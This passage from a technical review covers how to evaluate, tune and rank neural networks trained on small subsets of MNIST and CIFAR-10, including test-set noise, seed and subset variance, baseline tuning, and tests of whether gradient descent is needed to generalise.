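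*Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) criticised this habit in research on semi-supervised learning, where a model learns from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. Researchers there commonly kept 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels for training and, according to *DMT* (2020), tuned on 5,000 validation images. The 2018 paper estimated how many validation images it takes to measure a model's error to within ε, using Hoeffding's inequality, which holds whatever the true error is:

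P(measured error is within ε of true error) > 1 − 2e^(−2mε²)

Here m is the number of validation images. For 95% confidence and ε = 0.01, m must be ln(40) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400, many times the number of labels available for training. The paper also tested smaller validation sets, using models trained on 1,000 labelled photographs of house numbers. A set of 1,000 validation images was enough to distinguish some of the methods, but 100, a more realistic number for someone with 1,000 labels, was not, even when the methods were compared on the same images.

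*Image Classification with Small Datasets* shows how much an outside validation set helps. Each method in the benchmark was given 500 CIFAR-10 labels, tuned with about 300 for training and 200 for validation, and then retrained on all 500. One method, which replaces the usual loss with one based on angles, reached 52.4% this way. When the researchers instead scored a grid of settings directly on the 10,000 test images, the best result was about 5 points higher. That figure is too optimistic because the setting was chosen on the test images, and part of the gap may come from the original search missing good settings. Still, 5 points is more than the gap between the benchmark's plain baseline and its best method.

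Cross-validation makes better use of a small subset. The researcher divides the subset into five parts, trains on four, validates on the fifth, and rotates until each part has served once for validation. Buturović (2026), in *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, compared this with a single 80/20 split on medical images, scoring models by the chance that they rank a random diseased case above a random healthy one. Cross-validation shrank the average gap between validation and test scores by 0.116 with 100 chest X-rays and by 0.018 with 1,000. The final models were about equally good, though, so the fivefold increase in computation mostly made the validation score a better estimate of the test score.

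Retraining on the whole subset also reduces error. At the same MNIST slope, a network trained on only 600 of its 1,000 digits has about 30% more error than one trained on all of them. Error rates in two studies that both report n = 1,000 can differ by that much because only one study retrained its network on the full subset.

### Noise from the test images

Suppose that a trained model has probability p of labelling a random test image correctly. Score each image 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. The mean score is p, and because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, the mean of the squared score is also p. The variance of one score is therefore p − p² = p(1 − p). Adding up m independent scores gives a variance of m·p(1 − p), and dividing the sum by m to get the accuracy divides the variance by m². The standard error is the square root of the result:

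standard error = √(p(1 − p)/m)

| True accuracy | 10,000 test images | 1,000 test images | 200 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.49 points | 1.55 points | 3.46 points |
| 90% | 0.30 points | 0.95 points | 2.12 points |
| 99% | 0.10 points | 0.31 points | 0.70 points |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so if the test set is cut to 1,000 images along with the training set, a measured accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about ±1.9 points. The formula is also less conservative than Hoeffding's inequality for sizing a validation set. Measuring accuracy to within one point takes about 3,500 images if the true accuracy is 90% and 9,600 if it is 50%.

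The formula ignores errors in the test labels and assumes that the model's mistakes are independent. That assumption is doubtful for the cleaner half of MNIST's test set, which comes from only 48 writers. If a model misreads one of a writer's fours, it probably misreads most of them, and the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

When two models are tested on the same images, the gap between their accuracies depends only on the images that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose model A scores 40% and model B 38% on 10,000 test images, with A alone right on 1,100 and B alone right on 900. The standard error of the gap is about √2,000 / 10,000, or 0.45 percentage points. It would be 0.69 points if each model had its own 10,000 test images.

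Averaging over many training runs removes only part of this noise. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) separates the test error that changes from run to run, which averaging shrinks, from the error that any network trained on the same data would make on those particular test images. Only additional test images reduce the second part. Small-subset studies have plenty, because training on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images leaves 49,000 labelled training images unused. Testing on these as well as the official 10,000 cuts the standard error at 40% accuracy from 0.49 to 0.20 percentage points. The extra images don't count towards the label budget as long as no one uses them to choose settings. The official score is still worth reporting separately, for comparison with other papers.

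### Noise from the subset and the seed

With 10,000 test images and only 1,000 training images, the choice of training images probably matters more than the choice of test images. Many studies nevertheless draw one subset and repeat the training on it with different seeds.

Two benchmarks by overlapping teams show the risk of relying on a single subset. *Tune It or Don't Use It* (Brigato, Barz and colleagues, 2021) compared methods on one fixed subset of 500 CIFAR-10 images, training each method ten times. The plain baseline reached 58.2% and beat Harmonic Networks, which build their image filters from fixed wave patterns, by a statistically significant 1.7 points. A year later, *Image Classification with Small Datasets* used three subsets, with ten runs on each, and Harmonic Networks won by 2.8 points, 58.0% to 55.2%. The later benchmark also repeated the tuning for each subset, so the choice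 of images may not fully explain the reversal. But the 2021 significance test covered only new seeds on the same 500 images with the same settings, and the result reversed when those changed.

A simple formula shows why. Let D be the number of subsets, S the number of seeds tried on each, and σ_subset and σ_seed the standard deviations that each source causes by itself. Leaving out the test images, which are the same throughout,

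variance of the mean accuracy ≈ σ_subset²/D + σ_seed²/(D × S)

Brigato and colleagues report a spread of 0.9 points across the baseline's ten runs, which estimates σ_seed. Suppose that σ_subset is 1.2 points. Ten runs with different seeds on one subset then give a standard error of √(1.2² + 0.9²/10) ≈ 1.23 points, while one run on each of ten subsets gives √((1.2² + 0.9²)/10) ≈ 0.47. The fixed-subset study would also underestimate its error, because the spread between its runs implies a standard error of only 0.9/√10 ≈ 0.28 points, less than a quarter of the real one.

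In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured sources of variance on five tasks, including a convolutional network on the full CIFAR-10. They varied each source 200 times while holding the others fixed. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Initial weights usually caused less than half as much, and the order of the training images and rerunning the hyperparameter search each caused about as much as the initial weights. Varying only the initial weights, which was the usual practice, gave at best the precision of two complete reruns, however many seeds were used. These proportions may not carry over to small subsets, because resampling changed the test images as well as the training images, and a simple model of test-set noise explained most of its effect.

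Direct measurements on 1,000-image subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 are scarce. In the closest design, Buturović trained on five subsets of medical images with the same five seeds on each, at subset sizes from 100 to 3,000, and used a statistical model that treats subset and seed as separate random effects. The same layout works for MNIST and CIFAR-10. To estimate σ_subset², one can average the accuracy over the S seeds for each subset, take the variance of those averages, and subtract σ_seed²/S.

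Researchers should also check that changing the seed changes the data. In the text-planning experiments of *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026), two of the three seeds selected the same held-out problems. The result differed by 1.5 points between those two seeds and by 11.0 points when the problems changed, so the spread over three seeds understated the true variation. Reporting the best seed is worse, because its advantage may not carry over to other test data. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites Jordan's 2023 finding that seeds which did better on one set of test data did no better on average on another, with a correlation of only 3.1%.

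### A worked comparison

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether method B beats method A when trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The researcher draws ten subsets, trains both methods on each with a new seed, and tests all twenty networks on the official test set. The numbers below are invented, but the accuracies and spread are typical for small convolutional networks trained on this many images.

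| Subset | A | B | B − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.1% | 38.6% | +1.5 |
| 2 | 35.8% | 36.5% | +0.7 |
| 3 | 38.4% | 39.0% | +0.6 |
| 4 | 36.2% | 38.1% | +1.9 |
| 5 | 37.9% | 37.5% | −0.4 |
| 6 | 36.6% | 37.9% | +1.3 |
| 7 | 39.0% | 40.2% | +1.2 |
| 8 | 35.4% | 37.2% | +1.8 |
| 9 | 37.5% | 37.8% | +0.3 |
| 10 | 36.1% | 37.2% | +1.1 |
| Mean | 37.0% | 38.0% | +1.0 |
| Standard deviation | 1.19 | 1.06 | 0.71 |

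A paired comparison uses only the last column. The standard error of the mean difference is 0.71/√10 ≈ 0.22 points. With ten differences, Student's t distribution has nine degrees of freedom, so a 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors either way, from 0.5 to 1.5 points in B's favour.

An unpaired comparison treats the two columns as independent. Its standard error is √((1.19² + 1.06²)/10) ≈ 0.50 points, and its interval runs from −0.1 to 2.1, which includes zero. Pairing helps because an easy subset raises both scores, and subtracting one from the other removes most of that shared variation.

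The design has an 80% chance of giving a significant result when the true difference is about 0.7 points with pairing, or 1.5 without. Detecting 0.3 points would take about 46 subsets. Intervals are much wider with three runs, because the multiplier rises from 2.26 to 4.30. In *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026), a gap of 0.1 points over three seeds had an interval from −0.62 to +0.82. Ten runs with the same spread would have narrowed it to about ±0.2 around the gap.

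The ten subsets are nearly independent, since two random draws of 1,000 from 50,000 share only about 20 images. Draws of 25,000 would share about half their images, which would make the interval too narrow. The interval in the example reflects variation in subsets and seeds but not in test images, because every network was tested on the same 10,000.

B won on nine subsets out of ten. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend counting wins like this, and would call B better only if its estimated chance of winning is clearly above 50% and plausibly as high as 75%. In their simulations, researchers who compared single runs missed about 75% of the real improvements, while those who used this rule missed about 30%. But the method that wins more often can still have the lower mean. When Eve and colleagues trained two language models to rate reviews, one won in roughly 70% to 85% of single runs but had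 a slightly lower mean because it occasionally failed badly. Readers can notice this only if the paper shows the individual runs.

### Percentage points and error ratios

A's error is 63% and B's is 62%, so B's one-point advantage removes about 1.6% of A's mistakes. On MNIST, a one-point gain from 97% to 98% accuracy cuts the error from 3% to 2%, which removes a third of the mistakes.

The same thing happens with published results. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* lists earlier error rates for Mean Teacher, a semi-supervised method that cut the error from 20.66% to 12.31% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, and from 12.32% to 3.95% on house numbers with 1,000 labels. The error fell by about 8.4 points both times, which is 40% of the mistakes on CIFAR-10 and 68% on house numbers.

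The choice between percentage points and ratios matters most when comparing sample sizes. Suppose two methods have 10% and 8% error on 1,000 digits, and both errors fall as n^(−0.4). At 60,000 digits the errors are about 1.9% and 1.6%. The gap has shrunk from 2 points to 0.4, but the better method still makes 20% fewer mistakes, and the two learning curves are parallel on logarithmic axes. The ratio is the natural measure for a theory about exponents, while the difference in points shows how many more test images a method gets right. When errors are very low, the ratio can exaggerate a difference because a few images change it a lot.

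### What a paper should report

For readers to judge a result on a small subset, they need:

- the label budget, how it was split between training and validation, and whether the final models trained on all of it
- whether the draws were balanced or simple random ones, with the image numbers or code needed to repeat them
- the number of subsets, the number of seeds on each, and whether the researchers repeated the tuning for every subset
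- which test images they used, how many, and whether test scores influenced any choice
- the score of every run, or at least the mean and spread, with a note saying whether "±" means a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval
- for any comparison, the paired difference, its confidence interval and the smallest difference the design could detect
- both methods' error rates, so that readers can work out the gap in points and as a ratio

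## Training, tuning and ranking models on small subsets

Averaging over many subsets reduces the effect of chance, but it does not correct for training a network badly on all of them. The accuracy of a network trained on 1,000 images depends heavily on the number of training steps, the learning rate, the penalty on large weights, the use of distorted copies of the images and the size of the network. Researchers often copy these settings from work on the full dataset, and some published methods have looked better than they were because the methods they were compared with used copied settings.

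### An epoch is shorter on a small subset

An epoch is one pass through the training set. With batches of 128 images, it takes 391 steps on all of CIFAR-10 and 8 steps on a 1,000-image subset. Reusing a 160-epoch schedule from the full dataset on the subset therefore cuts training from about 62,600 steps to 1,280.

Studies differ in how long they train models on small subsets. Arora and colleagues trained their ResNet-34 for 160 epochs at every sample size. Brigato and Iocchi (2020), in *A Close Look at Deep Learning with Small Data*, compared plain convolutional networks with a ResNet and used more epochs for smaller subsets. Bornschein and colleagues defined an epoch as the number of steps needed to go through the full dataset, so their networks took the same number of steps on every subset.

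| Study | CIFAR-10 images | Batch size | Epochs | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Arora and colleagues | 1,280 | 160 | 160 | 1,280 |
| Brigato and Iocchi | 100 | 32 | 400 | about 1,250 |
| Brigato and colleagues | 500 | 10 to 50 | 500 | 5,000 to 25,000 |
| Bornschein and colleagues | any number | 256 | 50 (full-size) | about 9,800 |

Short training also weakens weight decay, a common way to keep weights small. Weight decay adds a pull towards zero to every step:

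w ← w − η(∂L/∂w + λw)

Here η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of weight decay. Arora and colleagues used λ = 0.0005 and a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell tenfold after epochs 80 and 120. They also used momentum, which carries 90% of each step's motion into the next and so multiplies the total effect of each update by about ten. With these settings, weight decay alone would shrink the weights by only about 4% in 160 steps. On the full dataset, the same schedule runs for about 50,000 steps, and weight decay alone would shrink the weights almost to nothing. The same λ is therefore a much weaker constraint on a small subset.

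### Learning rate and weight decay

Brigato and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, which has more channels per layer than a standard ResNet, on 500 CIFAR-10 images with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. A learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, which are typical for the full dataset, gave about 46% accuracy, while the best pair gave about 58%. Tuning only the learning rate and leaving weight decay at its usual value gave similarly poor results. The best pairs were close to a region where training diverged, so a careless search can easily miss them.

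Across the six datasets in the study, the best learning rate η for an ordinary network ranged from 0.0007 to 0.0074, and the best weight decay λ ranged from 0.0004 to 0.018. Higher learning rates tended to go with weaker weight decay. This makes sense because each step removes a fraction ηλ of every weight, so a change in one setting can partly make up for a change in the other.

Other experiments seem to point the opposite way. *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization* (2018) and a follow-up, *Further advantages of data augmentation on convolutional neural networks* (2019), compared networks with and without weight decay and dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training. When trained on 10% of the data, the networks without either did better. But these experiments kept the regularisation strengths that earlier researchers had tuned on the full dataset, and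 the 2019 paper suggests that those values no longer suited the smaller sets. Brigato and colleagues searched for new values and found that small subsets need stronger weight decay. Both results count against reusing settings tuned on the full dataset.

Giving every model the same settings can bias a comparison. *On What We Can Learn from Low-Resolution Data* (2026) tested 12 strengths of weight decay, from 0.001 to 2.5, on 10% of CIFAR-10, with five seeds for each. The vision transformer's accuracy rose quickly, peaked at a weight decay near 0.05 and then declined, while the convolutional network's changed much less. Using one value for both could make the transformer look much worse than it is.

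### Specialised methods and their baselines

Poorly tuned baselines have made many specialised small-data methods look better than they are. Brigato and colleagues retested eight such methods against a standard network trained with the ordinary loss. For each method they tried 250 combinations of settings on the CIFAR-10 subset, training on about 300 images and stopping unpromising trials early. Even without early stopping, each search would take 37.5 million passes of a single image through the network, fewer than five ordinary 160-epoch runs on the full dataset would take. The compute needed is therefore a poor reason to skip tuning on a small subset.

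The tuned baseline averaged 67.9% over the six datasets, behind Harmonic Networks at 68.7% and ahead of the next best method at 64.9%. *Image Classification with Small Datasets* repeated the comparison with ten methods and five datasets. The tuned baseline averaged 70.2%, and again only Harmonic Networks, at 74.0%, clearly beat it. With default settings, the baseline averaged 57.7%, which would have put it behind all ten methods.

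The follow-up benchmark also compared the original papers' results with its own. Positive numbers in the table show how many percentage points the specialised method beat the baseline by.

| Method | Training images | Lead in the original paper | Lead after tuning both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Hybrid Networks (fixed filters in the early layers) | 500 from CIFAR-10 | +8.2 | −1.3 |
| Harmonic Networks | 500 from CIFAR-10 | +6.2 | +2.8 |
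| Auxiliary Learning (extra training targets) | about 6,000 bird photographs | +7.3 | −9.8 |
| Cosine loss | about 6,000 bird photographs | +15.7 | −3.9 |

Most of the change came from the baselines. The cosine loss scored 67.6% in its original paper and 66.9% in the retest, while its baseline rose from 51.9% to 70.8%. The CIFAR-10 comparisons are not exact, because the subsets and test sets differed. The baselines improved even though the retest used a slightly harder test set, ciFAIR-10, which replaces test images that duplicate training images.

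Careful tuning also worked well in open competition. Barz, Brigato and colleagues (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for the VIPriors Data-Efficient Image Classification Challenge*, reached 69.7% accuracy on a version of ImageNet with 100 images per class, using only standard models, tuning and common competition tricks. That beat half of the 2021 entries. The organisers dropped the classification track in 2023 because they felt competitors had moved on to more applied tasks, according to *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors* (2025).

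Brigato and Mougiakakou (2023), in *No Data Augmentation?*, raised the baseline on ciFAIR-10 with 500 training images to 66.5%, 8 points above the tuned baseline of 2021. They used a larger network and a longer schedule, and chose the learning rate and weight decay with a rule based on the size of the trained weights. A new method that beats a 58% baseline may therefore still be worse than ordinary training done well.

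### Distorted copies of the images

Data augmentation helps only if the distorted image still resembles the images in the test set. *Self-paced Data Augmentation for Training Neural Networks* (2020) trained a small convolutional network on 1,000 images from each dataset.

| Distortion | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5% | 97.8% |
| Mirror images | 50.2% | 93.4% |
| Small shifts | 56.2% | 98.2% |

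Mirroring nearly tripled the error on MNIST because a mirrored 3, unlike a mirrored frog in CIFAR-10, is no longer a valid example of its class. The effect also depends on sample size. On 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, mirroring lowered the accuracy from 69.3% to 68.1%.

These are the best test scores from each run, so they are somewhat optimistic. Still, 48.5% without augmentation is far above the 37% that Tahir and Katz's small convolutional network reached with the same number of images, and Brigato and Iocchi's best plain network reached 48.1% with only 800. A score well above 37% on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images may therefore come from better training rather than extra data.

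The effect of augmentation can also depend on the network. In *Data-Efficient Augmentation for Training Neural Networks* (2022), strong augmentation of 50 random CIFAR-10 images per class raised the accuracy of a ResNet-20 from 66.2% to 74.4% but lowered that of a much larger Wide ResNet from 61.3% to 57.7%. The ResNet-20 was more accurate in both cases, but strong augmentation widened its lead from 4.9 to 16.7 percentage points.

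### Large networks on tiny training sets

Bornschein and colleagues tested whether large networks overfit tiny training sets, and so whether researchers should shrink the network along with the data. They used subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and EMNIST, which extends MNIST to letters and has 47 classes. They ran 30 seeds for the comparisons on the smaller datasets and five on ImageNet.

Each run trained on 90% of the available images and set aside 10% for calibration. The calibration images were used to choose a learning rate separately for each model and sample size. For five CIFAR-10 networks taken from a public collection of designs, the split was 50/50.

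The calibration images also served to correct overconfidence. A network turns its scores z into probabilities, and temperature calibration divides all the scores by a number T first:

p(class i) = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

Suppose a network chooses between two classes, always scores its choice 6 points higher than the other class, and is right 90% of the time. If the scores are divided by a temperature T = 1, the network gives its choice a probability of 99.8%, and its average loss is 0.60. With T = 3, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.33. Its accuracy is still 90%, because T doesn't change its choices. Bornschein and colleagues learned T during training without letting it affect the network's weights. Without calibration, the test loss of large networks on small subsets rose sharply as training went on, while the test error mostly stayed flat. The loss rose mainly because the networks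 became overconfident in their wrong predictions.

With this correction, larger networks did no worse even on tiny sets. When trained on only about 2.3 ImageNet images per class, a ResNet-101 with 16 times the usual number of weights did as well as the standard one. The width needed for near-best results was about the same for 10,000 images as for 1.2 million. Brigato and Iocchi's results agree, although their paper emphasises the value of simple networks. Of their three plain convolutional networks with strong dropout, the widest had the highest accuracy at every training-set size from 100 to 12,800 CIFAR-10 images.

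Bornschein and colleagues then compared different kinds of network and found no pair whose learning curves crossed by more than their uncertainty. They proposed a "ranking-hypothesis", which holds that if two sufficiently large networks are trained with a well-tuned optimiser and stay well beyond the interpolation threshold, the one that does better on average at one sample size will also do better at every other size drawn from the same source. They counted a network as large enough if doubling its number of weights brought no noticeable improvement. They excluded logistic regression, a linear classifier, because it cannot grow in this way.

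If the hypothesis is right, researchers can choose between large networks using a small subset and expect the choice to hold on the full dataset. The choice might even be more reliable, since the gaps between models were often largest at intermediate training-set sizes. In one ImageNet test with an automatic stopping rule, training on 128,000 images took four to seven times fewer steps than training on all 1.28 million.

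The researchers know of no theoretical argument for the hypothesis that model rankings are preserved across training-set sizes. On CIFAR-10 the models performed similarly and the uncertainty was large, so small changes in their ranking could have gone unnoticed. At the smallest sizes, every model performs near chance, so there is little difference between them to rank.

The paper also suggests a score that uses the whole learning curve. A network trained only on the preceding images predicts each label, and the losses are added up. On MNIST, a convolutional network's total was about 3,060 lower than that of a fully connected network with dropout, or roughly 0.05 per image. The paper prints identical numbers for CIFAR-10, which is almost certainly a copying error.

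### When rankings change with sample size

The ranking of learning methods in general often changes with sample size. Viering and Loog cite a comparison in which the learning curves crossed in 15 of 36 cases, though they also cite papers that found no crossing. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) therefore recommends benchmarks with several sample sizes. *Strategies and impact of learning curve estimation for CNN-based image classification* (2023) fits learning curves to results on small samples to predict which network will perform best on the full set. The ranking hypothesis covers only large, well-tuned networks, so these crossings do not refute it.

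The infinite-width kernel of Arora and colleagues beat ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 subsets of up to 640 images but not at 1,280. On the full dataset, *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) compared convolutional networks with the kernels that correspond exactly to their infinitely wide versions, without augmentation or batch normalisation. The models below all average each channel over the image before the final layer.

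| Layers | Network, 50,000 images | Kernel, 50,000 images | Kernel, 2,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63.8% | 70.5% | 49.7% |
| 4 | 80.9% | 75.9% | 51.1% |
| 6 | 83.8% | 76.7% | 51.7% |
| 11 | 82.9% | 77.4% | 51.9% |
| 21 | 83.3% | 77.1% | 52.2% |

The networks lead by 5 to 7 points at every depth except three layers. The two papers suggest that the kernel does better than the networks on small samples and worse on large ones. An infinitely wide network is surely large enough for the hypothesis to apply, so this reversal looks like a counterexample.

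However, the tuning condition fails. Arora and colleagues trained their ResNet-34 with the same default learning rate and weight decay at every sample size, and for only 160 steps on subsets of 160 images or fewer. Reporting its best test score over all epochs raised its results, but probably not enough to make up for the poor settings. Brigato and Iocchi trained their widest plain network on subsets of the same sizes, also without augmentation, and it beat the kernel at every size, usually by 3 to 5 points. Those were best-epoch test scores too, so the true lead is probably smaller. But if a suitable network beats the kernel on small samples as well as large ones, the curves need not cross.

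Brigato and Iocchi found a crossing of their own, between the widest plain network and a ResNet-20. Augmentation moved it.

| CIFAR-10 images | Plain network | ResNet-20 | Plain network, augmented | ResNet-20, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31.9% | 23.3% | 32.5% | 26.6% |
| 800 | 48.1% | 38.5% | 52.6% | 46.9% |
| 1,600 | 53.9% | 44.7% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| 3,200 | 59.5% | 51.3% | 67.7% | 71.0% |
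| 6,400 | 64.8% | 62.3% | 73.0% | 79.4% |
| 12,800 | 69.8% | 71.5% | 77.2% | 84.8% |

Without augmentation, the ResNet needs more than 6,400 images to overtake the plain network, but with augmentation it catches up at 1,600. A comparison on 800 images would therefore favour the plain network, even though it trails the ResNet by nearly 8 points on 12,800.

This crossing also falls outside the hypothesis. The ResNet-20 ran with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, the same pair with which the Wide ResNet lost 12 points on 500 images. Once tuned, the Wide ResNet reached about 58% with 500 augmented images, more than either of these networks reached with 800. The networks may also have been too small. The plain network was still improving with width at 12,800 images, and Brigato and Iocchi tried only one width of ResNet-20.

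These cases therefore don't refute the hypothesis, but partly because its conditions are so demanding. A critic could reasonably object that poor tuning can explain away almost any crossing. A convincing counterexample would need two networks that are each tuned at every sample size and each so wide that doubling the width would not improve them. For researchers who use default settings, the ranking on 1,000 images is a poor guide to the ranking on 50,000.

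### Pretrained networks

Pretraining means training a network on other data or another task before training it on the labelled subset. It can make a small labelled set much more useful. *Infrared Object Detection with Ultra Small ConvNets* (2025), for example, found that very small networks pretrained on ImageNet could match or beat larger ones trained from scratch.

Pretraining, however, changes what a study of generalisation measures. A network trained from small random weights on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images must learn what a dog looks like from about 100 dogs. A network pretrained on ImageNet has already learned from 1.28 million labelled photographs, many of them of dogs, so it mostly learns from the 1,000 CIFAR-10 labels which of its existing features go with each class. Its test accuracy measures how well ImageNet features transfer, and is weak evidence of how much a network can learn from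 1,000 images alone.

*Image Classification with Small Datasets* for this reason did not allow pretraining on outside data in its benchmark, but tested it separately on three datasets of images other than ordinary photographs.

| Dataset | Best method from scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 69.7% | 75.9% |
| Satellite images | 92.0% | 94.2% |
| Medieval manuscripts | 77.3% | 75.2% |

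Pretraining helped less as the images became less like ImageNet photographs, and it hurt performance on handwriting. It would probably help much more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and the difference would reflect ImageNet's content as well as the difficulty of the two datasets.

Pretraining on the subset itself avoids this problem. One method in the benchmark, Distilling Visual Priors, first trains a network without labels on the same 500 CIFAR-10 images, then uses it as a teacher for the final classifier. It reached 57.8%, against 55.2% for the tuned baseline. Because the method uses no outside images, its result still reflects learning from 500 examples. Pretraining on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images without their labels is an intermediate case, since the network still gets few labels but sees far more images.

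The best pretraining method can also change with sample size. *Data-Efficient Classifier Pretraining Through Diffusion Models* (2026) compared several methods on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. SimCLR, which trains a network to recognise two crops as parts of the same picture, did best on subsets, while DINO, another method that needs no labels, did best on the full datasets. The paper suggests that SimCLR does well on such images because the object fills most of the frame, so nearly every crop contains it. Its advantage might disappear on photographs with small or off-centre objects.

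Pretrained networks also need their own tuning. *Twin* (2024) proposes a way to choose the learning rate and weight decay without validation images, and reports that the best settings regularise less when the pretraining data resemble the new task. Settings tuned for a network trained from scratch on 1,000 images could therefore regularise a pretrained one too much.

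## Testing whether gradient descent is needed for generalisation

LeCun conjectured in 1998 that gradient descent itself keeps large networks from overfitting. One way to test this is to train networks without gradient descent and see whether they generalise as well. Since 2023 several groups have tried this on subsets of 2 to 2,500 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and they have reached opposite conclusions. Differences in sample size and a badly trained baseline explain some of the disagreement. One proposed reconciliation depends on whether you measure the gap in percentage points or as a ratio of errors.

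### The volume hypothesis and Guess and Check

We can treat a network with 10,000 weights as a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions, with one coordinate per weight. Some networks that fit a given training set generalise well and others badly. According to the volume hypothesis, those that generalise well fill much more of the space than those that generalise badly, so any method that reaches zero training error will probably find one that generalises well, and the choice of optimiser matters little.

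Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed the hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. They attributed the bias of neural networks to the "volume disparity of different basins in the loss landscape" (quoted in Scherlis and Belrose, 2025, *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*). A basin is a region of weight space where the loss is low.

The purest test is Guess and Check:

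1. Draw every weight at random, for example uniformly between −1 and 1.
2. Run the training images through the network.
3. Keep the network if it labels all of them correctly. Otherwise discard it and draw again.

The networks kept are a random sample of all those that fit the training set. Their average test accuracy therefore estimates how well a typical fitting network generalises, and the share of guesses that succeed estimates the share of the weight space that fits the data.

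Random guessing quickly becomes impractical as the training set grows. A classifier that picks one of two labels at random for each image fits n training labels with probability 2^(−n). This probability is 1 in 65,536 for 16 images, 1 in 4.3 billion for 32, and 1 in 10^301 for 1,000. With ten classes the probability is 10^(−n), so fitting ten images, one per class, would take about 10 billion guesses.

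Real networks can beat this baseline because random weights tend to produce simple functions, which are often enough for easy tasks. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, ran Guess and Check on 128 images of zeros and sevens, where random labelling would have needed about 3 × 10^38 guesses per success. But the number of guesses needed still grows roughly exponentially with n, and they kept almost all their experiments to 32 images or fewer.

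There is a theoretical reason to expect Guess and Check to generalise. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, summarise it from earlier work by Berchenko and by Buzaglo and colleagues. Suppose that a random draw produces a network that labels every possible image correctly with probability p. Guess and Check then stops after about 1/p guesses on average, or sooner, however large the training set. A network whose true error exceeds ε fits n random images with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). The expected number of such bad networks that pass the check within 1/p guesses is therefore below

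e^(−εn) / p

which is tiny once n is well above ln(1/p)/ε. If p is 2^(−100) and n is 1,000, a surviving network almost certainly has less than 8% error. Finding it could take 10^30 guesses, though, so the theory covers cases that nobody can run. It also gives no hint of how large p is for a real network and real digits.

Pakman and colleagues also conclude from this argument that volume is a consequence of the preference for simple functions, not an explanation in its own right. Whether a network generalises well depends on the test images as well as the training set, so the claim that good networks fill most of the space explains little until someone shows why the real task favours the functions that random weights produce.

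### Comparable accuracy on a handful of images

Chiang and colleagues trained LeNet, an early convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images, using 2 to 32 training images in all. According to their slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, the network can overfit so badly that it labels every training image correctly and still gets 10,000 test images wrong. Yet the Guess and Check networks did about as well as those trained with SGD, and much better than linear models.

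For larger samples and more classes, Chiang and colleagues used other searches that need no gradients. Pattern Search changes one weight at a time, and a greedy search tries random points near the best network so far. Both generalised about as well as SGD. As they acknowledge, these runs don't directly support the volume hypothesis. A search that keeps improving one network does not return a random sample of the networks that fit the training data.

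The claim that Guess and Check matches SGD also depends on which networks one compares. The hidden units in these networks output max(z, 0), so doubling all the weights in a layer doubles the final scores without changing any prediction. It does change the loss, and scaling up the weights of a network that already fits the training set can bring its loss close to zero. Chiang and colleagues therefore divided out the size of the weights before computing the loss, sorted the networks into bins by this normalised loss, and compared methods within each bin.

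Their slides acknowledge that SGD would do much better without the bins, because most Guess and Check networks have a higher normalised loss. Comparing within bins makes sense if the question is whether gradients add anything beyond reaching a low loss. But SGD reaches a low normalised loss and Guess and Check seldom does, so the bins hide SGD's advantage if the question is whether it finds better networks than a random draw from all those that fit the training data.

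### A starting point that stalled SGD

Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 2,000 LeNets, each fitted to the same 16 MNIST images, eight zeros and eight sevens, and tested on all 2,008 zeros and sevens in the test set. With Chiang and colleagues' initial weights, uniform between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy and Guess and Check 82.8%. With a standard initialisation, SGD's average rose to 96.3%, so Guess and Check made 4.6 times as many errors.

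The standard method, Kaiming initialisation, shrinks the initial weights according to the number of inputs to each layer. Weights between −1 and 1 are much larger and produce very large scores. As soon as the network classifies the training images correctly, its loss and gradients are almost zero. SGD then hardly moves, and the decision boundary stays close to the training images. Guess and Check doesn't have this problem, because the scale of a layer's weights doesn't affect the network's predictions. The original comparison therefore had the same flaw as one with an untuned baseline, since it compared random networks with SGD runs that had stalled almost at once.

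Peleg and Hein also tested whether SGD improves networks that already fit the training data. They started it from 500 networks with zero training error that Guess and Check had found, and average test accuracy rose from 82.5% to 95%. So SGD does not just stop at the first network that fits. For this task, the networks that generalise well seem to be a small minority of those that fit, which directly contradicts the volume hypothesis.

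Comparing networks within loss bins does not support the original claim either. After a single epoch, SGD networks have about the same spread of normalised losses as Guess and Check networks, but they still generalise better within each bin.

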